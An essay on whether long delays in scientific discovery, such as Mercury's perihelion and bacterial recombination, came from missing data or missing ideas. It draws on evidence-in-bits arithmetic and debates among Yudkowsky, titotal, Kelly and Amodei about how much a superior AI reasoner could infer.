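# Whether historical delays in discovery reflect missing data or missing ideas

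## What "missing data" and "missing ideas" mean

The delay of a discovery is the time from the first record of an observation to its accepted explanation, which is often long and can be decades or even centuries. Historians have studied these delays, and people who argue about how much a very capable artificial intelligence could achieve have recently turned to them too, because a delay seems to measure what human reasoners overlooked. If the evidence for a theory was published fifty years before anyone found the theory, the delay came from missing ideas, and a better reasoner could perhaps have found it fifty years sooner. If a necessary piece of evidence became available only at the end of those fifty years, the delay came from missing data, and better reasoning would have changed little.

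Three cases come up more than any others.

| Observation | First record | Explanation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allows | 1859, Urbain Le Verrier | 1915, Albert Einstein's general relativity | 56 years |
| Tiny grains in water never stop jiggling (Brownian motion) | 1827, Robert Brown | 1905, Einstein's theory; 1909, Jean Perrin's measurements | 78 to 82 years |
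| The coastlines on the two sides of the Atlantic match | 1596, Abraham Ortelius | 1912, Alfred Wegener's hypothesis of drifting continents; 1960s, plate tectonics | about 370 years |

The start and end dates in each row are debatable, so a delay means little without them. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper on large language models and scientific invention, Zahavy (2026) dates Le Verrier's finding to 1845, which would add fourteen years to the Mercury row. Wegener had an explanation in 1912, but most geologists rejected it, so the last delay ends in the 1960s.

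Of the three cases in the table, only Mercury's orbit was an anomaly, meaning a measurement that disagrees with accepted theory by more than its known error. No accepted theory in 1827 predicted how far a grain in water should move, and none in 1596 predicted the outline of a coast.

### Four senses of "the data existed"

People who think a discovery came late tend to say that the data existed all along. They can mean at least four things by this.

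1. Somebody saw the effect, but nobody measured it. A family knows that the back bedroom is cold. Nobody has ever hung a thermometer there, so nobody can say whether it is two degrees colder than the rest of the house or eight.
2. Somebody measured the effect, but too coarsely. A bathroom scale that shows whole kilograms cannot tell a dieter whether last week took off 300 grams.
3. Somebody measured the effect well, and the result fits several theories. The electricity bill has doubled and the meter is accurate to the last unit, but a failing freezer, a new heater or a neighbour's cable would each produce the same number.
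4. All the pieces were in print, and nobody had joined them. A heart specialist has one prescription on file, a dentist has another, and a leaflet in the box warns against taking the two drugs together. No single person has read all three.

Philosophers of science call cases like the electricity bill underdetermination, meaning that the same data fit several incompatible theories.

These cases are hard to sort into data problems and idea problems. The cold bedroom case lacks a measurement, but only because nobody thought to take one. In the prescriptions case, the information is there and only needs to be read, but a reader who had never heard that drugs can interact would overlook the leaflet.

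### What a discovery needs first

A prerequisite is a measurement, concept, mathematical tool or instrument without which a discovery could not have been made or tested. General relativity needed all four kinds. Zahavy's account includes the measurements showing that bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass, which Newton had confirmed to about one part in a thousand and Loránd Eötvös later to one part in a billion. The concept was Einstein's 1907 idea that acceleration mimics gravity. In 1912 he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for the mathematics of curvature. Without good telescopes and clocks, astronomers would not have noticed that Mercury strayed from its predicted position.

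The prerequisites for inventions are somewhat different. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* lists scientific foundations, components, materials, manufacturing techniques and a market. The aeroplane, for instance, could not be built before the internal combustion engine. A theory doesn't need a market, but somebody has to think the question is worth asking. Concepts also affect the other prerequisites, because they often determine what people measure.

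The best-documented example is in *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986). Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum had found in 1946 that bacteria can recombine their genes sexually, and forty years later Lederberg and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman asked why nobody had found it sooner. The experiment was feasible in principle by 1908, when Browning used drug resistance to mark microbes, though on a different organism and with a negative result. The obstacle was mostly belief. Ferdinand Cohn had concluded in the 1870s that bacteria reproduce only by splitting, and in 1875 he gave them a class name meaning "fission fungi", so everyone who used the label repeated the claim. From 1881, bacteriologists who used Robert Koch's method for growing pure cultures learned to treat any variation as contamination. Experiments on variation got a reputation for error, and careful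 people avoided them. Even Martinus Beijerinck, who rejected the dogma that bacteria never vary and knew the work on plant hybrids, still believed that they only split.

The 38 years from 1908 to 1946 are a candidate for headroom, meaning how much earlier a better reasoner could have reached the discovery. They are not a delay, because nobody had recorded bacterial sex and then failed to explain it. Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that a discovery could have come earlier only if scientists of the earlier time had methods that could achieve it, could have understood it, and could have seen why it mattered. They think bacterial sex met all three conditions by the 1930s at the latest, when geneticists would have grasped the result at once. They also concede that any such judgment is "retrospective conjecture". Anyone making it already knows the answer and is therefore exposed to hindsight bias,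 the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known.

### Reading and measuring

"A better reasoner" can mean a passive one, which has only the observations already on record, or an active one, which can also request new measurements with the instruments of the time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes nearly the same distinction for AI systems, between what a system can read with its initial access and what it can learn only by measuring or experimenting. Luuk also uses Archimedes to argue that even exceptional intelligence cannot make up for missing prerequisite knowledge.

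The household examples show that what a reasoner can work out can depend on whether it is passive or active. A passive reasoner can only rank the possible causes of the doubled electricity bill by plausibility, because each would produce the same bill. An active reasoner can switch off the freezer for a day and read the meter. In the cold bedroom, a passive reasoner can guess that a window is draughty, while an active one can ask for a thermometer. The distinction makes no difference for the prescriptions, because everything relevant is already on paper.

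An active reasoner could get a finer reading from the bathroom scale, though this is less obvious. The dieter could pick up hundred-gram bags of sugar, one at a time, until the display jumps to the next kilogram, which would give a reading about ten times finer from the same scale. Some of the headroom for an active reasoner comes from tricks like this, and it is hard to estimate afterwards because the record contains only the measurements that people thought of making.

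The same delay can therefore have different headroom for a passive reasoner and an active one. In 1908 nobody had published an observation of bacteria exchanging genes, so a passive reasoner could at most have suspected that they do. An active reasoner with the same suspicion could have asked for an experiment to test it.

### Counting evidence in bits

The evidence needed to settle on one hypothesis is usually measured in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely hypotheses remaining. Suppose someone has picked one of 1,024 equally likely options, and you can ask yes-or-no questions. A good first question leaves 512 options, a good second question leaves 256, and after ten such questions one option remains. Identifying it takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

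Real evidence is noisier. Yudkowsky (2007), in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, imagines a box that always beeps for the right answer and also beeps for a quarter of the wrong ones. A beep is then four times as likely for the right answer as for a wrong one, and since 4 = 2², it is worth 2 bits. In general the bits are the base-2 logarithm of that ratio:

bits = log₂ [ P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false) ]

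Five independent boxes give 10 bits, which is not quite enough to identify one of 1,024 options. About one of the 1,023 wrong options will pass all five boxes by luck, which leaves two candidates and an even chance of choosing the right one. Bringing the risk of error below 1% takes about seven more bits. Yudkowsky's own example is a lottery with 131,115,985 combinations, a little under 2²⁷. There, 28 bits bring the odds to two to one in favor of the right combination, and 34 bits bring the risk of error below 1%.

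In the formula, underdetermination occurs when two theories predict the same reading. The ratio between them is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the reading provides no bits for choosing between them, however precise it is. It may still provide many bits against another theory that predicted something else.

Zuckerman and Lederberg report that the techniques of 1946 detect recombination in only about 5% of strains of *E. coli*, the species in which Lederberg and Tatum found it. A failed attempt on one randomly chosen strain is therefore 95% likely if bacterial sex exists and certain if it does not, so the failure provides only about 0.07 bits of evidence against the idea. Someone with the right hunch would have had to try about fourteen randomly chosen strains to have an even chance of at least one success. A scientist who gave up after two or three would have been reasoning badly from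 almost no evidence, but it is easy to see how those failures could have seemed like an answer.

A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay objected that the number of wrong theories is unlimited, so nobody can say how many bits of evidence a scientific theory needs. Yudkowsky's rule does allow for unequal starting odds, since a hypothesis that is less likely beforehand requires more evidence. But in practice somebody also has to think of the hypothesis. Bits rule out options on a list, and in a lottery that list is complete before the draw. In 1859, no astronomer had curved spacetime on the list of possible explanations for Mercury's orbit.

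### Two readings of a long delay

On the missing-data reading, a long delay mostly reflects the time people needed to build instruments and take measurements, so better reasoning could have shortened it only a little. The Technium's *Thinkism* holds that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take time, whoever designs them. The history of invention lends some support to this reading. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and found that most could not. Different people have also reached the same result independently at about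 the same time. Kelly's *Convergence* (2010) gives examples including the liquefaction of oxygen and the electrolysis of aluminium, where the rival discoveries came within about a month of each other. Such near-ties suggest that the last prerequisite had only just arrived, and that a reasoner a generation earlier would have lacked it too. The missing-data reading has most trouble explaining cases like bacterial sex, where a usable method went unused for decades.

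On the missing-ideas reading, scientists mostly had the observations but took a long time to find the idea that explained them, so headroom could run to decades. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, takes this view of relativity and plate tectonics, among others. Zahavy argues it at length for general relativity. When Einstein began, Mercury's orbit was the only known misfit with Newton's laws, and astronomers blamed it on an unseen planet. Einstein was motivated by a conflict between the concept of gravity acting at a distance and the new field theories of electromagnetism, and no amount of fitting curves to measurements would have produced his theory. Jeannot and Zahavy both doubt that language models can make such a leap, so one can hold this reading and still expect little headroom for a machine. Jeannot suggests giving an AI all the scientific data up to 1905 to see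 whether it finds special relativity. The organisers of such a trial would have to guard against leakage, where later knowledge slips into material meant to stop at an earlier date. Historians who call an idea overdue run a similar risk, because they already know which idea succeeded.

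## The argument that long delays leave room for a better reasoner

The best-known argument that long delays leave a lot of room for a better reasoner comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In four short essays from 2007 and 2008, he argued that scientists often hold enough evidence for a theory well before their field accepts it, and that a reasoner much better than Einstein could have managed with a tiny fraction of what Einstein knew. The first claim is fairly easy to defend, but the second led to a long dispute about how much such a reasoner could infer from watching an apple fall.

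### Finding a theory uses up most of the evidence

In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to test a prediction of general relativity during a solar eclipse. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted his prediction, he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky defends this reply with arithmetic.

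Suppose there are 100 million possible theories and one of them is right. A test that only one wrong theory in a million would pass provides about 20 bits of evidence, but about a hundred wrong theories would still pass it. It takes about 27 bits to make the right theory more likely than not, and only seven more to raise its probability above 99%.

Yudkowsky applies the same arithmetic to hunches. A brain that settles on one theory in 100 million without 27 bits of relevant evidence can only be right by luck. Einstein's equations were right, so he probably had enough evidence when he first wrote them down. Having only just enough would be an odd coincidence, because many more possible amounts of evidence lie well above the threshold than right at it. If general relativity takes 29.3 bits to find, a physicist with 29.5 bits would be slightly more than half sure of it, while one with 40 bits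 would be almost certain.

*Faster Than Science* (2008) repeats the point for the roughly 4 billion equations that can be written in 32 bits. Yudkowsky says there that raising one of them to a probability of 10% takes far more evidence than raising it from 10% to 90%. The first step works out to about 29 bits and the second to a little over six.

Readers objected that Einstein may have been one lucky theorist among many confident ones. But luck can replace only a few of the 27 bits of evidence needed, because a hundred physicists backing a hundred different theories at random would save their field about 6.6 bits.

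The argument has a bigger gap as a measure of headroom, because it doesn't establish when the evidence became sufficient. It shows at most that the evidence was sufficient by November 1915, when Einstein finished the theory. A better reasoner would have gained decades if the evidence was already sufficient in 1870, but not if it became sufficient only in 1914.

### Known laws as evidence about the next law

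The bits had to come from somewhere, and planetary measurements supplied few of them. Yudkowsky believes that Einstein used Mercury's orbit only at the end, as a check. His reconstruction in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, so absolute speed should have no place in the laws of physics.
2. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism contain a fixed speed, the speed of light. Einstein reformulated physics so that only relative speeds have meaning, and the result was special relativity.
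3. He then made the same demand for acceleration. Someone in a closed room should not be able to tell whether the room is accelerating north or the rest of the universe is accelerating south.
4. The mass that resists a push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which would be a strange coincidence if gravity were an ordinary force. Electric charge, for example, has no such tie to mass. If gravity is a kind of inertia, the two masses have to be equal, and the Earth follows the nearest thing to a straight line through a spacetime that the Sun has curved.
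5. The new theory also had to agree with special relativity and conserve energy and momentum. Einstein took the simplest theory that did all this, and Mercury's unexplained motion came out of it.

On this account, Einstein used the known laws as data. He learned from them what physical laws tend to look like, which narrowed the possibilities for the next one. Similarly, someone who has found four light switches in an unfamiliar house, each at shoulder height and on the handle side of the door, can usually find the fifth in the dark.

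Yudkowsky also imagines an Earth where physicists kept the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and patched Newton's theory with one correction after another, including one for clocks that ran fast in aeroplanes. Eventually somebody merged all the corrections into Einstein's equations. People on that Earth would wrongly say that nobody could have found the equations without the clocks. A list of a discovery's prerequisites may likewise include steps that people only happened to take.

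His own list of ingredients allows a rough estimate of how much sooner general relativity could have been found. Maxwell published his equations in 1865, and Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces appeared in print in 1868. If those were the last things needed, a good enough reasoner could have found the theory about 47 years before Einstein did. But in 1868 the ether was still a reasonable explanation of why light has a fixed speed, and Albert Michelson and Edward Morley did not publish their failure to detect the Earth's motion through it until 1887. A passive reasoner who needed that result could have preceded Einstein by at most 28 years. An active reasoner could have asked for the experiment sooner, if the optics of the time were good enough.

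Yudkowsky himself warns that people remember the scientists who reasoned correctly from the least evidence, because they made their discoveries first, and that many attempts to do physics from an armchair have failed. He advises people to collect all the evidence they can unless experiments are very expensive or dangerous.

### Half a megabyte from the stars

The much stronger claim appears in *That Alien Message* (2008), which is mostly a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star per second, each getting brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when it has transmitted 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

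The scientists work out that the bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. After ten years of work, they have two leading theories. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by fixed rules. Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the automaton theory predicted. A third grid arrives ten years later and shows how the motion is changing, which forces a major revision. After that, the grids hold few surprises. To guard against theories that only fit in retrospect, the scientists give bright students the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224.

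The story illustrates how much more people might get out of one picture if they spent ten years on it. It isn't evidence that this would work, because Yudkowsky chose a universe that his scientists could figure out. He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently, and that a "Bayesian superintelligence", meaning one that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, would do far better. He writes that if it were connected to a webcam, it would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might consider Newton's mechanics more likely. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

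Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can learn. One more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. He thinks people wrongly assume that this limit must be close to human performance, and he compares it to the power of a supernova, which is also limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

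The limit he has in mind is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It works as follows:

- Treat every possible hypothesis as a computer program that prints out observations.
- Give a program that is L bits long a starting weight of 2^(−L), so that each extra bit halves the weight.
- As observations arrive, throw out every program that printed something else.
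- Predict the next observation by letting the surviving programs vote according to their weights.

In symbols, the total weight of the programs that agree with the observations x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

If two programs have printed the same thing so far and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight. It keeps that advantage until their predictions differ. Solomonoff induction also deals with the objection that nobody can list all the wrong theories, since its list contains every program. No real machine can run it, because it would need infinite computing power and there is no general way to find out whether a given program will ever print its next symbol. It is therefore an upper limit on what a reasoner could get from data, and it is hard to say how close any physical reasoner could come to it.

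### What a webcam can see

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist with a PhD, wrote a long reply to the apple passage. In titotal's reading, the passage claims that a superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of hypotheses after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is a stronger claim about belief than Yudkowsky made, at least for general relativity.

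titotal agrees that the first few frames are extremely informative. Going from no picture of the world to one picture rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its centre shift more than those at its edges, and some of its markings disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. That is enough to guess that it is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that its speed is changing. The gains then shrink very quickly.

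| Frames seen | What they add | What still fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapes, colours, shading | Any law of motion |
| 2 | Movement, and depth if the apple turns | Any law under which the apple moves that far |
| 3 | One value for the acceleration | Any law under which the apple speeds up by that much |
| 4 to 20 | Growing confidence that the acceleration is constant | Every law that gives a constant acceleration |
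| 2,000 | A slightly more exact value | The same laws as after 20 |

At thirty frames a second, a falling apple drops about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first, which a webcam could detect. But constant acceleration is a weak clue to the cause, because several explanations fit it. The camera might be on a spaceship that is accelerating upwards. The ground might pull equally on everything, or act on some hidden property like charge. Objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away.

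Newton's law predicts that gravity gets stronger as the apple falls, by about six parts in ten million over two metres. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's at the Earth's surface are smaller still, around one part in a billion. A webcam that measures the acceleration to within a few percent cannot detect either difference, so each further frame gives almost no information for choosing between these theories.

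The spaceship is an interesting rival because Einstein started from the same idea in 1907. A reasoner that took it seriously would already have one of the main concepts of general relativity, but no reason yet to prefer the whole theory.

titotal's best-known example has two apples in the frame. Newton's law says that they attract each other, but the video shows them falling side by side without getting any closer, so a naive viewer might count it as evidence against Newton. The attraction is far too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

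F = G·m·m/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the attraction by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post gives 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s², more than ten times too small, apparently because titotal did not divide by 0.1. In empty space, the apples would collide after a little over a day, not the five days in the post. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion. During a two-metre fall, which lasts about 0.64 seconds, each apple moves towards the other by about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, a tenth of the radius of a hydrogen atom. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the attraction. More videos would not solve this either, because two apples close together also change how the air flows around them.

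In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two objects in a laboratory, using a 160 kg ball, a balance that responded to tiny twists, and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody does an experiment like that by accident. A passive reasoner watching apples will never get the measurement, but an active one could ask somebody to build the apparatus.

titotal's post also has a trick in it. It shows readers a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and invites them to work out how a superintelligence could get general relativity from them. At the end titotal reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, and that neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's is in the code that made them. Any reasoner that confidently derived relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

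### A kilobyte of physics and megabytes of pixels

Several readers thought titotal was imagining a clever physicist, when the claim was about a reasoner close to the limit set by Solomonoff induction. One commenter estimated that the equations of general relativity or quantum theory fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain a couple of megabytes. On this view, the images hold about two thousand times as many bits as it takes to write the equations, which is more than enough data.

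Another reader replied that the program has to print pixels, so it needs more than the equations for gravity. It also has to specify that a camera is taking a photo on a planet about the size of the Earth, and that this planet has apples. These linking rules probably take far more bits than the laws themselves. A Solomonoff reasoner counts the program's total length, so it might well prefer messier physics if that made the linking rules shorter. The first commenter guessed that the linking rules would come to about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video would be plenty, but nobody in the exchange could check either guess.

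Even if the budget is big enough, the relevant bits may be missing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate" takes 200 bits to write as a program, and that general relativity plus an unseen planet takes 1,000. Both programs predict the same positions for the apple, so the odds against relativity are 2⁸⁰⁰ to 1 after the third frame and the same after the three-millionth. General relativity could overcome those odds only if its extra length helped to explain something else in the frames.

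Some readers suggested that a reasoner could start from how light behaves on the apple's skin, work out Maxwell's equations and get to relativity from there. They also suggested it could ask which laws of physics allow apples, grass and cameras to exist, since Newton's mechanics alone probably doesn't. The first route is limited by the camera, because an ordinary one records only three broad bands of colour at each pixel, not a full spectrum. The second has to account for the computer-generated apple, which can exist without any chemistry.

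Much of the disagreement is about what "consider" means. A Solomonoff reasoner has general relativity on its list before it sees any frames, because its list includes every program. Yudkowsky's claim is true in that sense, but the apple plays no part in it. If "consider" means that the apple would make the theory probable, titotal's objections seem decisive to me. Yudkowsky presumably meant something in between, that the theory would be one of a manageable number that the superintelligence would bother to work through. That may be true for a mind that found curved geometry as natural as flat geometry. But titotal fairly replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the frames provide usable knowledge.

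The two sides disagreed less in the discussion than their original posts suggest. One participant argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory for a reasoner with the right mathematics. The reply was that this is defensible for somebody who knows everything Einstein knew, but not for somebody who has seen three pictures. The first case is the relevant one for historical delays, because a reasoner in 1890 would have had Maxwell's equations, centuries of astronomy and many failed theories. titotal also says that an AI with the same information as human scientists could have found the laws of physics much faster than they did, as long as somebody had done the experiments.

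An earlier exchange on the same forum shows how easily researchers can give a machine most of the answer. In 2009, researchers at Cornell University had a program that found conserved quantities, such as energy, in records of moving objects. A contributor offered it as a first step towards the apple claim. A critic replied that the researchers had chosen heavy objects and short runs so that air resistance hardly mattered, reduced the scene to a few positions and speeds, and told the program to look for quantities that stay the same. The critic compared this to supplying 89 of the 90 bits and admiring the machine for finding the last one. Yudkowsky agreed, and called the demonstration "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". By his own arithmetic, most of the information needed to find a law goes into choosing what to measure and what kind of law to look for.

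### Thinking and experiments

Kevin Kelly published his essay against "thinkism" on his blog, The Technium, in September 2008, four months after the alien story. He was criticizing a scenario from Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute. In that scenario, an AI solves the protein folding problem in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, receives proteins by courier two days later and mixes them into a device that builds more advanced machines. *That Alien Message* ends in nearly the same way, with the humans persuading an alien to mix some vials. Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He says nobody could read all the past experiments on nuclear fission and produce a working fusion reactor in a day, and even a computer simulation of a cell has to be checked against real cells, which grow at their own speed. But he accepts that a superhuman AI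 would speed up science and ask questions that no human would ask.

The folding step of that scenario has now happened. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, predicted structures much better than decades of careful physical modelling had. It learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. A better reasoner did get something new out of old data, but it needed a very large amount of it, and collecting that took decades of the work Kelly describes.

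In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later restatement on The Technium, Kelly adds creativity, imagination and persistence to the things that intelligence lacks, and says that the most imaginative people often succeed where the smartest don't. This weakens his case that the delays reflect missing data. If scientists lacked imagination, the observations may already have been there, and a more imaginative reasoner could have used them sooner.

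Dario Amodei takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he is more specific than most about the limits of what intelligence can do. Borrowing from economics, he argues that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. The limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. His example of missing data is particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help particle physicists much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

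He expects much more in biology. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, for several reasons:

- A small number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many "could have been made" years earlier. He cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which bacteria use as part of their immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, he says, and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Whether that history is right is a question for the section on CRISPR.
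- Successful projects were often small or an afterthought, so money was probably not what held them back.
- Many of the discoveries do not depend on each other, so an AI could pursue them in parallel.

Repeated success is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because a scientist with one big discovery gets better funding, better students and more attention for the next. The argument from late discoveries is stronger, but it depends on the details of each case.

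Amodei thinks fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology could fit into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that a hundred years could fit into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, animals take time to grow, and some things "can't be deduced logically". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is mostly about the risks, he repeated that AI could contribute to enormous advances in biology.

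Amodei and Kelly disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they are writing about different reasoners. Kelly's thinker is passive and only reads and contemplates all the literature. Amodei's AI designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things. He complains that people keep mistaking it for a tool that only analyses data. Yudkowsky's reasoner, which learns through a webcam, is the extreme passive case. Someone could reasonably think that it would learn very little and that an active AI would still speed up biology a great deal.

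The same split appears in more recent arguments about quantum gravity, the unfinished theory that would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. Economist Writing Every Day's *Will LLMs get us the Missing Data for Solving Physics?* (2025) considers the suggestion that even a smarter language model could not find this theory, and asks why. One answer, from the physicist Brian Greene, is that testing string theory, a leading candidate, would take a particle accelerator the size of a galaxy. The largest one today is 17 miles around. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems more hopeful about what reasoning can do. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that he asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model that solved quantum gravity, and could explain how, would count as artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full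 range of human mental abilities. Deutsch said yes. Even a good explanation would leave open whether the theory was true, and testing string theory would still take the galaxy-sized accelerator.

Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* describes the pessimistic view, or "bear case", that AI only matches patterns, while physics advances through new concepts, such as Riemann's geometry for general relativity, none of which were "discoverable in existing data". Yudkowsky would agree that no list of planetary positions contains Riemann's geometry. But Riemann needed no new measurements to invent it, so the example also counts against the view that discoveries were delayed by missing data. The bear case depends on whether machines can invent concepts, which the history of physics cannot settle.

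Particle physics gives some idea of what happens when ideas become easy to produce. An account that OpenAI published in March 2026 describes physicists who use its reasoning models to build and test explanations for unexpected collider results. Theorists already rush to explain every such result, a habit they call "ambulance chasing". They propose new particles or forces and simulate whether these could produce the signal without contradicting other results. A model that does this faster adds candidate explanations and removes those that conflict with existing data. When several candidates survive, the physicists still need another run of the collider to choose between them.

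## Mercury's perihelion: a measurement that fitted several theories, 1859–1915

Late nineteenth-century astronomers were in much the same position with Mercury as those collider physicists. They had one precise number that Newton's theory did not explain, several possible explanations, and no observation that clearly showed which was right.

Under Newton's law, a planet with no company except the Sun would trace the same ellipse for ever. Its perihelion, the point of the orbit nearest the Sun, would always lie in the same direction. Other planets also pull on it, so the ellipse slowly turns and the perihelion creeps around the Sun. Seen from the Earth, Mercury's perihelion advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, give a breakdown that comes from the astronomer Gerald Clemence:

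| Cause | Advance (arcseconds a century) |
|---|---|
| Slow swing of the Earth's axis | 5,025.6 |
| Venus | 277.9 |
| Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Earth | 90.0 |
| Other planets and the Sun's slight flattening | 10.0 |
| Sum | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Left over | 42.6, give or take 0.9 |

The largest entry comes from the Earth's motion rather than Mercury's. The Earth's axis takes about 26,000 years to swing round, and it carries the astronomers' frame of reference with it. The remainder is under 1% of the total, or about a tenth of an arcsecond for each of the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

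Le Verrier began working on Mercury in 1840 and published a first theory in 1843. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) reports that this theory disagreed with the transit of 1848, when Mercury crossed the face of the Sun. Le Verrier did not yet say whether the error was in his calculations or in the physics. By 1859 he had redone the calculations thoroughly enough to trust the disagreement. He used 397 ordinary sightings from the Paris Observatory and 14 transits, which fixed Mercury's position to about one arcsecond. According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), errors of several minutes remained, and he could not believe that observers as experienced as Lalande, Cassini and Bouguer had made them. When he added 38 arcseconds a century to the perihelion's motion, the fit became almost perfect. In 1882 the American astronomer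 Simon Newcomb, using better calculations and transits going back to 1677, raised the figure to 42.95.

Such a slow drift shows up only over many decades, so to detect the anomaly Le Verrier needed good timings made long before he was born. He also needed a full account of how every other planet pulls on Mercury.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier had already dealt with a similar problem in the orbit of Uranus, which had drifted from its calculated path in the decades after William Herschel discovered it in 1781. He complained that people had suggested every possible explanation without any evidence, including drag from the ether, a large moon, an unknown planet, and a law of gravity that became less exact far from the Sun. He took the idea of an unknown planet seriously and worked out where it had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched that part of the sky from Berlin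 and found Neptune within one degree of his prediction.

Thirteen years later, astronomers had much the same explanations to choose from for Mercury, and one of them had just succeeded for Uranus. Newton's law had also survived earlier misfits. The Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the Earth, moves round too, and for more than sixty years after Newton's *Principia* astronomers could not account for its full motion. Hill, in *On the Part of the Motion of the Lunar Perigee*, blames this on their failure to imagine that the smaller corrections in the calculation produced more than half of the effect. He says that a large irregularity in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn remained unexplained for a similar reason. Counting Uranus, Newton's law had eventually explained three misfits. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for how likely a run of successes is to continue,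 gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80% for a fourth. The true figure for a well-informed astronomer was probably higher, since, as George Smith points out in *Closing the Loop*, no scientific theory had gone through more extensive or more stringent tests by 1887.

So Le Verrier proposed a planet, or perhaps a swarm of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, then reported seeing a small dark disc cross the Sun in 1859. Le Verrier questioned him closely, examined his instruments, and vouched for him at the French Academy of Sciences on 2 January 1860. The supposed planet was named Vulcan. James Watson and Lewis Swift reported more such bodies in 1878, but Asaph Hall concluded in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894) that none of them had been confirmed to astronomers' satisfaction. The Lick Observatory in California photographed the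 sky around the Sun during eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found no new planet.

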